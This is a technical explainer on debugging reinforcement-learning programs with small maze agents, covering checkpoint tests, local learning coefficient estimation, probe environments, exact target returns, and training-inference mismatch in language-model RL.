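Once the outputs match, the agent should earn its recorded return. The same seed won't reproduce the same episodes, because JAX and PyTorch generate random numbers differently. The tester can instead compare average returns over many episodes, make the agent always take its most probable move in both programs, or, on an open grid, compare exact returns.

Small, steady differences often come from conventions, and Elliott and colleagues' paper uses two for discounting. In its description of the maze, a mouse that reaches the cheese in one move gets a return of 1. Its general theory discounts even the first reward, so at a discount factor of 0.98 the same mouse would get 0.98. The theory works equally well with either convention, but the expected result of a test depends on which one the program uses. The best average return with randomly placed cheese would be 0.882 under the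 first and 0.864 under the second, and a few hundred episodes of a good cheese-seeker would be enough to show the gap.

If the program outputs a return above 1, which is impossible in this maze, it probably started a new episode after the mouse reached the cheese and added the second reward to the first. Timaeus's settings include a mask called "first_episode", which presumably prevents this.

### A test agent that hides the fault

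Suppose a program mistakenly swaps the rows and columns of every observation, and someone tests it with an agent from the drifting phase early in training. This agent ignores its input and moves up or left at random. It still reaches the top-left corner and its average return doesn't change, so the program passes the test.

A cheese-seeking agent fails at once, and its average return falls from 0.882 to exactly zero. If the mouse is three cells to the left of the cheese, the swapped observation shows it three cells above the cheese, so it moves down. The cheese is now above and to the right of the mouse, but the observation shows it below and to the left, so every further step takes the mouse further away until a wall stops it. Even a perfect cheese-seeker would never reach the cheese from any starting cell on the open grid, because it would have to make the last step from a neighbouring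 cell, where the swap always turns the one correct move into a move at right angles to it.

A corner-seeking agent would also expose the fault. In the top row it should move left, but the swapped observation shows it in the left column, so it keeps trying to move up into the wall until the episode ends.

The drifting agent is still useful for other tests. It detects most mistakes in the order of the actions, because any order that turns "up" or "left" into "down" or "right" sends it somewhere else. Of the 23 possible wrong orders, only three leave its behaviour unchanged.

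Even an untrained agent tests the limit on episode length better than a cheese-seeker does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow 128 steps, and Elliott and colleagues allow 64. No shortest path on the open 13 by 13 grid takes more than 20 moves, so a perfect cheese-seeker earns the same return under both limits. A mouse that moves at random often needs more than 64 steps, and it finds the cheese noticeably more often when it has 128.

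The agent `dr-3eneg5` from the 15 by 15 set probably runs to the corner wherever the cheese is. It could test whether the weights load, whether the walls are in the right place and whether the actions are in the right order, but it might behave normally even if the program failed to draw the cheese. A comparison of paths or returns could not catch that mistake, but a strict comparison of raw outputs could, because a trained network rarely ignores part of its input completely.

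The agent's behavior has to depend on the part that the test checks. If only a few checkpoints are available, a useful set would contain an untrained agent, a drifting agent and a cheese-seeking agent, all from the same run.

### Does the complexity estimate make sense?

The last check is of the tools used to analyse an agent. Researchers can check regret on an open grid against an exact calculation. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely a policy depends on its weights, is harder to check because the estimator always returns a number and nobody knows the true value for the maze network.

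*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method on which Elliott and colleagues based their estimator. Statisticians call each of its random walks through the weights a chain. Lau and colleagues write $\hat\lambda$ for the estimate and $n\beta$ for the factor that multiplies the average rise in loss (or regret, for an agent). The researcher chooses this factor, the step size and the strength of the pull back to the checkpoint.

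#### Chains that go wrong

Elliott and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 1,000, the strength of the pull to 200 and the step size to 0.000001, and used 4,800 levels for every step. They wanted chains long enough for the average regret to settle, and they describe three ways in which a chain can go wrong:

| What happens in the chain | What happens to the estimate | Settings that cause it |
|---|---|---|
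| The policy is often better than the checkpoint's, so the sampler is training the agent | It is too low, or even negative | weak pull, large $n\beta$, small steps |
| The policy is usually no better than an arbitrary one | It mainly reflects how much return the agent had to lose | weak pull, small $n\beta$, large steps |
| The regret hardly changes | It is mostly noise | strong pull, small $n\beta$ |

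The second problem is more serious for agents than for most other networks. The usual loss for a classifier can rise without limit, so it still shows how much worse the network has become when the weights are far from the checkpoint. An agent can't earn less than nothing, so once its reward reaches zero, more damage to the weights doesn't lower its reward any further.

Several chains from the same checkpoint should give similar estimates. If they differ widely, the estimate isn't reliable. Elliott and colleagues used five chains instead of the usual four because average regret varies more between chains than loss does in supervised learning. Even when the chains agree, they can all share the same error.

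#### A problem with a known answer

Lau and colleagues illustrate the LLC with two loss functions of two weights each. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the weights with a loss below $\varepsilon$ fill a circle of area $\pi\varepsilon$. This area shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the LLC is 1. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ stays low along both axes, so the area shrinks much more slowly as $\varepsilon$ decreases, and the LLC is 1/4.

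These examples make good tests because a correct program's answer is predictable. For the circular loss, it follows from the update rule for the basic sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If $g$ is the strength of the pull and $s$ the step size, a very long chain gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{2n\beta}{k\,(1-sk/4)},\qquad k=2n\beta+g$$

With $n\beta$ at 1,000 and the pull at 200, the estimates are:

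| Step size | Estimate (true value: 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.96 |
| 0.0005 | 1.25 |
| 0.001 | 2.02 |

At the smallest step size, the estimate is 9% too low because the pull keeps the chain closer to the minimum than the loss alone would. Larger steps raise the estimate. At a step size of 0.001, it is twice the true value, even though every chain is stable and they all agree. The fault becomes obvious only above about 0.0018, when the weights diverge. The estimate at 0.0001 is closer to the true value than the estimate at 0.000001, but only because the errors from the pull and the step size partly cancel.

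The second loss is a harder test: with the same pull and $n\beta$ and very small steps, the estimate is about 0.0004 instead of 0.25, because the pull keeps both weights so close to zero that the loss barely rises. Settings that work for one problem can be useless for another, so a pull of 200 may still be reasonable for the maze network, whose weights have a different scale.

Elliott and colleagues' sampler adjusts the step for each weight, so the numbers in the table don't measure their own error. They do acknowledge the general problem that SGLD with a fixed step size settles into a slightly wrong distribution, even for simple, bowl-shaped losses. Nobody knows how large this error is for a neural network. Gradually shrinking the steps removes the error in theory, but the proofs rely on assumptions that neural networks usually don't meet.

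Researchers repeat the estimate with different settings. Timaeus publishes a library for this, DevInterp, whose list of known issues describes LLC estimation as "more of an art than a science". Its documentation, Timaeus' *devinterp package*, describes a tool that runs the estimator over a range of step sizes and values of $\beta$ and plots the results. It is a good sign if the estimate hardly changes over some range, but if it moves with every change of step size, it reflects the settings more than the network.

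There is also no single correct value of $\beta$. Lau and colleagues use $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), other values are also valid and often make the sampler better behaved. Two estimates are comparable only if they come from the same settings.

#### Larger networks and other samplers

Deep linear networks are a useful step between a model with two weights and a network with 200,000. They have many layers but no non-linear functions, so the network only multiplies the input by a series of matrices. This is simple enough that mathematicians can derive the true LLC, though the derivation is still difficult. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

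Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, used these networks as a benchmark for samplers. They tested specially constructed weights with known LLCs in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. For more typical weights they stopped at about 10,000 parameters, because finding the true LLC requires solving a series of integer optimization problems that soon become too hard as networks grow. Samplers that adapt their steps to each weight did best. Elliott and colleagues use a sampler of this type.

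Another check is to compare SGLD with a sampler that corrects for steps that are too large. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes such a comparison with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which makes this correction by accepting or rejecting each proposed step. The two samplers gave matching estimates, and SGLD was faster. The network itself generated the test data, so the experimenters knew the true weights.

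MALA requires the loss over the whole dataset at every step, which takes too much computation for large models. An open grid is a rare exception because the exact regret is quick to calculate. Timaeus's program has a setting called "exact_solver_each_draw", which presumably calculates the exact regret at each point of the chain. Comparing a few estimates with and without this setting would show how much of their variation comes from sampling episodes.

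All these known answers test the sampler on ordinary losses. A deep linear network's loss has no upper limit, so it can't reproduce the problem of an agent whose loss is already at its maximum. A program can therefore pass the benchmark and still give misleading estimates for a maze agent.

For that reason, a stored agent with a published estimate is also useful. The drifting agent, which was useless for finding swapped axes, is the best choice here because its estimates varied least. In Elliott and colleagues' 25 runs, their standard deviation was 20% of the mean, compared with 26% for cheese-seekers and 37% for collecting agents. If someone reruns the method on a drifting checkpoint trained with the same alpha and discount factor and gets 280 instead of about 28, their program or its settings almost certainly differ from the original. A result of 31 would show only that the two programs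 agree, since nobody knows how close 28 is to the true LLC.

### What to keep with the weights

All these tests need something to compare with, and the weights alone provide very little. Anyone who wants to keep a checkpoint usable should also store the code version, the complete settings, the seed, the amount of training and some reference outputs.

The code version needs to identify one exact state of the program. For the 15 by 15 agents, davidquarel refers readers to a branch of *jaxgmg* named "david", but a branch is a line of development that changes whenever someone adds to it. A commit hash, the long code that the version-control program Git gives to each saved state, always refers to the same state.

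It is safest to have the training program save its own settings to a file, because people make mistakes when they record them by hand. In the notes on the 13 by 13 sweeps, the example folder's name contains "alpha_1e1", which literally means an alpha of 10, but the explanation beside it gives 0.1. Alpha is a share of levels, so it can't be 10 and the error is easy to spot. A wrong discount factor or wall density would be harder to spot.

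Even automatic records can have gaps. Timaeus's record of a short test run in March 2026 includes dozens of settings, the seed, the versions of Python, PyTorch and JAX, and the name of the computer, but the fields for the code's commit and branch are empty. A seed reproduces a run only with the same code, and this record does not show which version of the code was used.

Two projects outside alignment research are at opposite extremes in how easily others can use their saved networks. manugloeck's *DMRI pretrained checkpoints* stores each network with a frozen copy of its configuration and gives a few lines of code that load it. The weights in *drift-sampler artifacts* mean little without code that isn't public, according to the project's description. Its developers never switched on the option that makes training repeatable, so they keep the files because they can't reproduce the runs.

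#### The old set and the new one

Timaeus's 2026 repository *jaxgmg2_3phase_fast_tight* is much closer to the good extreme than the 15 by 15 set. It contains two sweeps of agents on the open 13 by 13 grid. The first combines eleven values of alpha, three discount factors and five seeds, for 165 planned runs of 10 billion steps each. Five runs failed, and Timaeus lists them by name. The second covers two combinations of alpha and discount factor, with 46 seeds each and 5 billion steps per run.

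| | 15 by 15 set | *jaxgmg2_3phase_fast_tight* |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | a branch name | Timaeus's main code repository, with no version |
| Settings | grid size, and alpha in the folder name | a list of shared settings and all values in the sweeps |
| Seed | none | in every run's name |
| Amount of training | the number 7168, without a unit | 5 or 10 billion steps per run |
| Failed runs | no information | five, listed by name |
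| Files for rerunning | none | three, including one for the failed runs |
| Reference outputs | none | none, but a link to the training logs |

The list of failed runs is useful because a user who couldn't find the run with an alpha of 0.45, a discount factor of 0.98 and seed 100 might otherwise suspect a faulty download or a mistake in their own program.

The newer repository still has problems. Every name ends in "pa_1", which probably refers to the number of previous actions that the network receives as input, but the shared settings show that this feature was off. Someone who relied on the names would build a network with an extra input, and the weights might not fit. Rerunning the sweeps requires Timaeus's own code, so the three files are of little use to anyone who doesn't have it. The repository is also a limited source of reference values for the LLC, because it has only five runs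 with the alpha and discount factor that Elliott and colleagues used for their main estimates.

#### From useful to obsolete

A checkpoint is most valuable as a test when a team is replacing its code, because for a while the team can run the same agent in both the old program and the unfinished new one. Timaeus could do this while it was moving from Farrugia-Roberts's JAX code to its own PyTorch training loop. The 15 by 15 agents would have been well suited to this test despite the gaps in what was known about them, because the old program could show what they did in any maze, and the new program only had to match that behavior.

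Once the team abandons the old program, it loses that source of answers. If a 15 by 15 agent then behaves strangely in new code, the fault may be in the code, the conversion of the weights, or the guess about the network's design or the grid size. The agent may also have always behaved that way, so the test doesn't narrow the search much. The later verdict that the checkpoints are "no longer useful" is therefore reasonable for Timaeus, which has newer agents with better records.

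*jaxgmg* is still public, so someone else who gets the right version running could load a 15 by 15 agent, choose a hundred varied mazes, and save the observations, the four outputs for each, and the mouse's paths. They could then use the agent and this small file to test any later program without the old code. Training a new agent on the open grid takes only about three hours, and restoring an old research codebase can easily take longer, so the effort makes sense mainly for someone who still uses *jaxgmg* or needs to know whether a new program reproduces the old one's results.

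## How does training a small agent expose faults in a training loop?

A saved agent can test every part of a program except the part that changes the weights. Testing that part requires training an agent and deciding whether the result is correct. This is hard because a faulty training program usually runs to the end without an error message and produces an agent that has learned something. With a small task, a programmer can work out the correct result in advance and compare numbers, instead of judging whether a learning curve looks right.

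### Why a learning curve is weak evidence

Faults in a training loop are hard to find partly because results vary by chance. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to control a simulated running robot, with the same settings but different random seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so some splits will show a large difference by chance. But anyone who had changed a line of code between the two groups would probably have attributed the difference to that change.

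Implementation details can also change results. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with TRPO, the algorithm it was meant to improve on, and found that most of PPO's advantage came from details that appeared only in the code or that its inventors had described as minor. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces how the official PPO code changed over time. A 2018 version scored 114 on the video game Breakout in its developers' benchmark, while the final version, from January 2020, scored 409 in the tutorial's own test.

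Later work found that the problem persisted. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five popular versions of PPO on 56 games. Three of the versions beat human players in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. Hundal and colleagues also repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of another algorithm, and two of the three outcomes they tested reversed.

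In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) measured how many faults can go unnoticed in a training curve. They trained PPO agents on four simulated control tasks and deliberately corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training program. In some runs, the program received an observation from the previous step or from a neighbouring copy of the environment. In others, it received a reward of zero or a false signal that the episode had ended.

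Gou and Lu first checked whether the training curve rose by a minimum amount. When only some values were wrong, this check detected at most 10% of faulty runs, and a comparison with ten fault-free seeds detected at most 21%. When every value was wrong, the first check still detected fewer than half. On the pendulum task the best possible return is 0, so when Gou and Lu replaced every reward with zero, the log showed a perfect score, although the agents' real returns were between −1,196 and −1,639.

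Most undetected faults did little harm to the agents' performance. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones in a clean environment. Nearly all of them ended with different weights, however, and the reward faults also put wrong returns in the log. These errors matter to researchers who compare returns with a theory, though they may not matter to someone who only wants a working robot. Gou and Lu caution that the faults may do more harm where rewards are sparse, as they are in the cheese maze.

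In a different check, Gou and Lu recorded every step at both the environment and the training program, then compared the two records. The comparison detected the corrupted data in all 585 faulty runs where they kept such records, and it added a median of 3% to the training time on the pendulum task. This result is less impressive than it seems, because they had defined these faults as differences between the two sides. The comparison can't detect mistakes inside the environment or in the code that learns from the data, so a task with a known answer is more useful for finding those.

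### Tasks that last one or two steps

Andy Jones's guide to debugging reinforcement learning uses a sequence of tiny tasks called probe environments. Each task adds one thing that can go wrong, so the first one the agent fails shows where to look. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* recommends the guide to users of AgileRL's training library. The table gives the correct results, including the critic's predictions of future reward, for a discount factor of 0.97.

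| Task | Correct result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one action, reward always 1 | the critic predicts 1 | the critic's loss or updates |
| One step, one action, reward equal to the observation (+1 or −1) | the critic predicts +1 and −1 | observations don't reach the network, or arrive with the wrong rewards |
| Two steps, one action, reward of 1 at the end | the critic predicts 0.97, then 1 | discounting |
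| One step, two actions, rewards of +1 and −1 | the agent nearly always takes the better action | the policy update |
| One step, two actions, and an observation that determines which action earns +1 | the agent takes the right action for each observation | the policy ignores the observation, or the program mixes up its data |

The wrong answers are informative too. If the critic predicts 0 for both observations in the second task, it has learned the average reward and isn't using its input. An agent that reliably picks the worse of two actions probably has a sign error in its update. The two-step task separates several faults in discounting:

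| Fault | Prediction at the first step | Prediction at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1 |
| No discounting | 1 | 1 |
| Exponent starts at 1 instead of 0 | 0.941 | 0.97 |
| Discount applied twice per step | 0.941 | 1 |
| Later reward never reaches the first step | 0 | 1 |

A program can make these comparisons. AgileRL's *Probe Environments* stores the correct values in each task's code. In the simplest task, every action earns a reward of 1 and the stored value is 1.0.

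One-step tasks can also expose faults in the log. Gou and Lu found such a fault in version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments. In one mode, after each environment's first episode, the log left out the first reward of every episode and counted one step too few. In the cheese maze, only the last move earns a reward, so the logged return would be wrong only for single-move trips, which make up about 3% of random starts on an open grid with 11 by 11 free cells. In a one-step task, every episode after the first would be logged with a return of 0 instead of 1.

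Elliott and colleagues' program has no critic, so it makes no value predictions for the first three tasks to test. The programmer can instead check whether the returns the program calculates before each update equal the values in the table.

Tests work best with the network and settings of the real experiment, because a two-input toy network doesn't test the maze agent's convolutional layers. The programmer can turn the maze into a one-step task by placing the cheese on one of the four cells next to the mouse and ending the episode after one move. A good agent will reach the cheese nearly every time, while one that can't see it will succeed in a quarter of episodes. The test should also run several copies of the environment in parallel, because a bug that swaps observations between copies can't appear when there is only one.

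One more task tests how the training code handles time limits. Suppose every step earns 1 and the program stops the episode after ten steps, with the same observation throughout. If the code treats the stop as an interruption and estimates the reward that would have followed, the critic should predict 1/(1 − 0.97), or 33.3. If the code treats the stop as a real ending, the critic will predict between about 5 and 8, depending on how the code estimates returns. ICLR Blog Track notes that the official PPO program treats the stop as a real ending, although treating it as an interruption seems more sensible for most environments. In the cheese maze, a mouse that runs out of time gets nothing, so the limit is a real ending.

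Some mistakes pass all these tests. On each pass through a batch of experience, PPO should shuffle the steps and divide them into portions, so that every step gets used. A post on the ICLR Blog Track describes a common mistake in which the program draws each portion at random instead. With the four portions and five passes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, this would leave out about 32% of the steps in any one pass, but only 0.3% over all five. The agent would learn almost as well, so a programmer would be more likely to find the mistake by reading the code than by training the agent.

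### The best possible return on an open grid

The next task is an open grid. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends testing an implementation on small problems with known optimal returns, such as grid worlds. *jaxgmg* includes open mazes partly for this purpose. If an agent passes the one-step tasks but fails on the open grid, the program probably has a fault that only appears over several moves, perhaps in how it resets the maze or continues an episode from one batch to the next.

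The target depends on shortest-path length. With 11 by 11 free cells, the mean shortest path is 10.08 moves to a cheese in the corner and 7.33 moves between two random cells. With 13 by 13 free cells, the means are 12.07 and 8.67.

The correct way to calculate the target return is to discount each trip first and then average the results. Putting the mean length into the formula for the return, $\gamma^{d-1}$, gives a target that is too low. For example, at a discount factor of 0.97, trips of 1 and 19 moves have returns of 1 and 0.578, which average 0.789. Their mean length is 10 moves, but a ten-move trip has a return of only 0.760.

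On an open grid there is a shortcut. The distance $d$ is the number of rows to cross plus the number of columns, so $\gamma^d$ is a product of one factor for the rows and one for the columns. If each side has $n$ free cells and the cheese is in the corner, the best average return is

$$\frac{(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})^2-1}{\gamma\,(n^2-1)}$$

Subtracting 1 removes the cheese's own cell, where the mouse can't start. Dividing by $\gamma$ is necessary because a one-move trip earns the full reward. When both the mouse and the cheese are on random cells, the best average return is

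$$\frac{A^2-n^2}{\gamma\,n^2(n^2-1)},\qquad A=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\gamma^{|i-j|}$$

These formulas give the following targets:

| Discount factor | 11 × 11, cheese in corner | 11 × 11, random cheese | 13 × 13, cheese in corner | 13 × 13, random cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.765 | 0.830 | 0.723 | 0.798 |
| 0.98 | 0.836 | 0.882 | 0.804 | 0.860 |
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.939 | 0.896 | 0.927 |

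For a mixture of levels, the target is $(1-\alpha)$ times the corner value plus $\alpha$ times the random value. With a discount factor of 0.97 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the target is 0.804 on the smaller grid.

A learning curve should approach its target from below, and will stay slightly below it as long as the agent samples its moves, because even a well-trained policy occasionally produces a bad one. If one move in a hundred goes in the wrong direction, trips between random cells take about 0.15 moves longer on average, which reduces the return by less than half a percent at a discount factor of 0.97.

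No policy can do better than the target, so a curve that stays above it is proof of a fault somewhere. This only works if the target is right. Someone who calculated the target from the mean path length for the corner levels would get 0.758 instead of 0.765, and would wrongly conclude that a perfect mouse was scoring higher than is possible.

Short tests need some allowance for chance. When cheese is placed at random on the smaller grid and the discount factor is 0.97, a perfect mouse's returns have a standard deviation of 0.09. The standard error of the average return is therefore about 0.009 over 100 episodes, and about 0.001 over the 9,600 episodes that Elliott and colleagues use in each update.

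### A fault of three percent

Suppose a programmer copies the return formula from Elliott and colleagues' general theory into the maze program, and the discount factor's exponent therefore starts at 1 instead of 0. This multiplies every return by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.97, the logged return for a perfect mouse on the smaller grid with randomly placed cheese is 0.805 instead of 0.830.

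The learning curve has the same shape as before and levels off at the same point in training. Without a target to compare it with, 0.805 looks like a good result. The agent isn't any worse either, because multiplying every return by 0.97 only makes the updates of an algorithm like REINFORCE 3% smaller, much like a slightly lower learning rate.

An average return that differs from the exact target shows that there is a fault but doesn't identify it. An average of 0.805 could come from an error in calculating the return or from a mouse that wastes exactly one move in every episode. Counting moves distinguishes the two. If the trips take 7.33 moves on average, the mouse is taking shortest paths and the fault is in the calculation. An even quicker check is to start the mouse next to the cheese, where the return for a single correct move should be exactly 1.

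A lower discount factor makes the fault easier to see. At 0.5, starting the exponent at 1 halves every return. At 0.999, the value Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, the error is only about 0.001. That is still about thirty times the average loss an agent like `dr-3eneg5` could incur by ignoring the cheese, so it would make an exact measurement of the agent's regret useless.

### When a plateau is not a fault

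A training curve that levels off well below its target often means something is broken. On the open grid, it can also mean the agent is in one of the long learning stages that Elliott and colleagues found.

The height of the plateau is a good clue because each stage has its own expected return. On the smaller grid, with a discount factor of 0.98 and an alpha of 0.6, a drifting mouse earns 0.35, a collecting mouse 0.49 and a cheese-seeking mouse 0.86. Curves from different seeds should level off at about the same heights, though they may leave each plateau at different times.

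If the program never draws the cheese, a mouse that takes a shortest path to the corner still finds the cheese by accident in some episodes, and earns 0.38 on average. A curve that stays at 0.38 is a reason to check the cheese's input grid. A curve at 0.49 suggests that the cheese is visible, since a collecting mouse has to choose its route based on where the cheese is.

Heights as close as 0.35 and 0.38 are easy to confuse, so it helps to look at the moves too. The programmer can move the cheese without moving the mouse and see whether the four action probabilities change. PyTorch's checklist likewise recommends watching the agent, because this can reveal bugs that don't show in a learning curve.

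Changing the mixture of levels is another way to test whether a plateau is a real stage of training or a fault. According to Elliott and colleagues, an agent trained at an alpha of 1 skips the drifting and collecting stages, because nothing in its training favours the corner. If the plateau disappears at an alpha of 1 and the return rises to about 0.88, the original plateau was probably a real stage. If the return stays far below that, a fault is more likely.

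The program may also be using a different alpha from the one in its settings. In a batch of 9,600 levels at an alpha of 0.6, about 5,710 should have the cheese outside the corner. If only about 570 do, someone probably typed 0.06, and a long collecting stage would be expected.

The length of the test matters too. At these settings, Elliott and colleagues' agents drifted for about 990 updates before they began to collect, so a test that stopped after 500 would end on the lowest plateau even if the code were correct. This delay makes quick debugging harder, which is a good reason to start with an alpha of 1.

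### Adding walls

On an open grid, the input that shows the walls is the same in every level, so a program could leave it blank without affecting the agent. Mazes are the first task in which the agent has to use this input, and they also test the code that generates levels.

Walls make targets slightly harder to calculate, because the shortest path depends on the maze. *jaxgmg* has a solver that finds the distance between every pair of cells in a maze. A program can use it to calculate $\gamma^{d-1}$ for each level in a batch, count levels without a path as zero, and average the results. The average is an exact target for the levels the agent has just played.

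Walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner levels, so the best possible average return there is only about 0.81. A programmer who hasn't calculated this maximum might look for a fault in an agent that already performs perfectly.

Tree mazes remove this complication because the mouse can always reach the cheese. An agent that does well in open and lightly walled mazes but fails in tree mazes may have no fault, because routes in tree mazes are longer and a mouse that moves at random early in training will often run out of time before it finds the cheese. Raising the time limit or starting the mouse closer to the cheese shows whether this is the problem. If the agent learns from nearby starts, the update is probably working and the agent needs more successful episodes.

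### Faults that small runs miss

A small run won't expose a memory problem that appears only on larger tasks. An ICLR Blog Track post gives the example of a common but incorrect version of PPO that stores whole episodes before learning from them. This takes almost no memory in a maze with a limit of 128 steps, but far too much in the strategy game StarCraft II, where an episode can last 100,000 steps.

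Other faults appear only when several machines or programs work together. Gou and Lu could check some code changes by rerunning the same seed and comparing the final weights byte for byte. This worked on one machine but not across two, because different builds of the physics simulator gave results that differed in the last binary digit at the first step. A maze with whole-number positions would avoid this difference, so training an agent there would not reveal that it might occur elsewhere.

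Low numerical precision also does less harm in the maze than in most environments, because the maze's observations contain only zeros and ones, which any common number format stores exactly. Rounding the observations, one of the faults that Gou and Lu injected, would have no effect here.

The discount factor is more vulnerable. In the low-precision format bfloat16, values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. A discount factor of 0.97 stored in this format becomes 0.96875, which is close enough for most purposes. But 0.999 becomes exactly 1, and the mouse no longer has any incentive to hurry. A test at 0.97 would miss this, so the two-step task is worth repeating with the settings of the real run.

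#### Two programs that should agree

For speed, most systems that train language models with reinforcement learning use one program to generate text and another to update the weights. Both should give every token (a word or piece of a word) the same probability, but their results differ slightly, a problem the maze agents largely avoid. The results differ because the two programs perform the same calculations with different low-level routines. Even one routine can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and rounding then produces a different sum.

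*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether differences between the probabilities computed by the text generator and the training program matter. It introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, and compares it with vLLM, a standard generator. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model improved at first but began to deteriorate after step 280, and its reward on training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.753.

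The same thing can happen in much smaller language models. In one experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward with vLLM fell in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. A test of a few hundred steps could have ended before the final collapse.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) explains the mismatch differently, as an optimization problem that grows during training rather than a fixed numerical error. When the model's answers suddenly became longer, lowering the learning rate stabilized training and reduced the mismatch. This finding is compatible with the VeXact comparison, which is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse because only the generator changed. The learning rate may determine whether small differences grow large enough to cause one.

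Reducing the mismatch may also take more than a better number format. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) reports that using the 16-bit format FP16 in both programs can reduce collapses, but that low-level routines and how a system divides work between processors contribute equally to the mismatch.

A maze agent could in principle have a similar problem if its program calculates probabilities differently when acting and when learning, but its short episodes would make the effect hard to notice. Suppose the two calculations differ by 0.001 in the logarithm of each probability, always in the same direction. The probability of a ten-move episode would be wrong by about 1%, while the probability of a 5,000-token answer would be wrong by a factor of nearly 150. This is an extreme case, because real differences partly cancel, but it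 shows why long answers are more sensitive.

AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* describes a sequence of small first tests for language models, much like Jones's. The model first learns to give one fixed digit, then a digit that depends on the prompt, then the answer to an arithmetic problem. Finally, it learns to navigate a space over several turns. In the second task, the prompts are 1, 2 and 3, and the correct answers are 2, 3 and 1. If the prompts are equally common, a model that ignores them can be right at most a third of the time.

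These tasks can show whether the prompt, the reward and the update work together. Because their answers are short, they are poor tests for mismatch between the two programs, even if the model learns every task perfectly. Directly comparing token probabilities is much more sensitive. In the VeXact study, a comparison over one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model found a position where the two programs gave different most likely next tokens, despite using the same weights.

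## What is gained and lost by using a small agent instead of a larger model?

A small agent takes little enough compute to train that researchers can do it hundreds of times, and its world is simple enough that they can calculate what they would otherwise have to estimate. However, they then have to argue that a result about an agent in a maze applies to larger models.

### What the experiments cost

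The developers of *jaxgmg* measured their library's speed on a MacBook Air with an M2 chip, using random moves and no network. The table gives their speeds for Cheese in the Corner and the time needed to simulate 200 million steps, the length of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' runs in that maze.

| Observation | Steps per second | Time for 200 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 13 by 13, zeros and ones | 3,200,000 | 1 minute |
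| 25 by 25, zeros and ones | 968,000 | 3.4 minutes |
| 13 by 13, colour image | 50,200 | 66 minutes |
| 25 by 25, colour image | 14,000 | 4 hours |

Rendering the grid in colour slows the simulation far more than enlarging it does, because the program has to fill in many pixels for every cell at every step. Giving the agent pictures instead of plain grids therefore slows the work from the first step, before the agent has learned anything.

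Training takes much longer than a minute, because the network must choose every move and learn from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 40 minutes for 200 million steps with domain randomization on an A100, a graphics processor built for data centres. That is about 83,000 steps per second. The regret-based methods took about 80 minutes because they also play many levels only to estimate regret. Elliott and colleagues reached about 450,000 steps per second on a consumer card, probably partly because their algorithm, REINFORCE, uses each batch of experience once, while PPO went through each batch five times in the slower runs.

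*NAVIX* (Pignatelli, Liesen and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar gap between simulation and training. It rewrites MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, in JAX, and reports that the new version runs more than 160,000 times as fast when simulating many agents at once. It also reports that experiments that took a week now take 15 minutes. That speedup is only about 670-fold, probably because most of the remaining time goes into learning once the simulation is this fast.

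Small runs can still require a lot of compute when there are many of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 1,200 GPU hours for their main experiments and another 2,660 for the follow-ups in their appendices, including 1,200 to test which edits ACCEL should be allowed to make. Elliott and colleagues trained about 200 agents in roughly 600 GPU hours. The two sweeps that Timaeus published later are larger, with 160 finished runs of 10 billion steps and 92 runs of 5 billion, or about 2.1 trillion steps in total. At 450,000 steps per second, this would take one graphics card 53 days.

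Analyzing a small agent can take more compute than training it. Each estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) takes five GPU hours, and Elliott and colleagues made up to 18 estimates for each of 25 agents, or up to 2,250 GPU hours in total. That is nearly four times what they used for training. Computing exact solutions can also be slow. The laptop in the *jaxgmg* tests generated 963,000 mazes per second with randomly placed walls, but found the shortest paths in only about 1,350 mazes per second. A 200-million-step run with 256 new mazes per cycle uses about 1.6 million mazes. The laptop could generate these in under two seconds, but solving them would take 19 minutes.

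#### Compared with a language model

All of this takes far less computation than reinforcement learning on a language model. The maze network that Elliott and colleagues describe performs about 1.7 million multiplications to choose one move. A language model performs roughly one multiplication per weight for every token it writes. The model in the VeXact experiments, which is small for a language model, has 1.7 billion weights, so writing one token takes about as much arithmetic as choosing a thousand moves in the maze.

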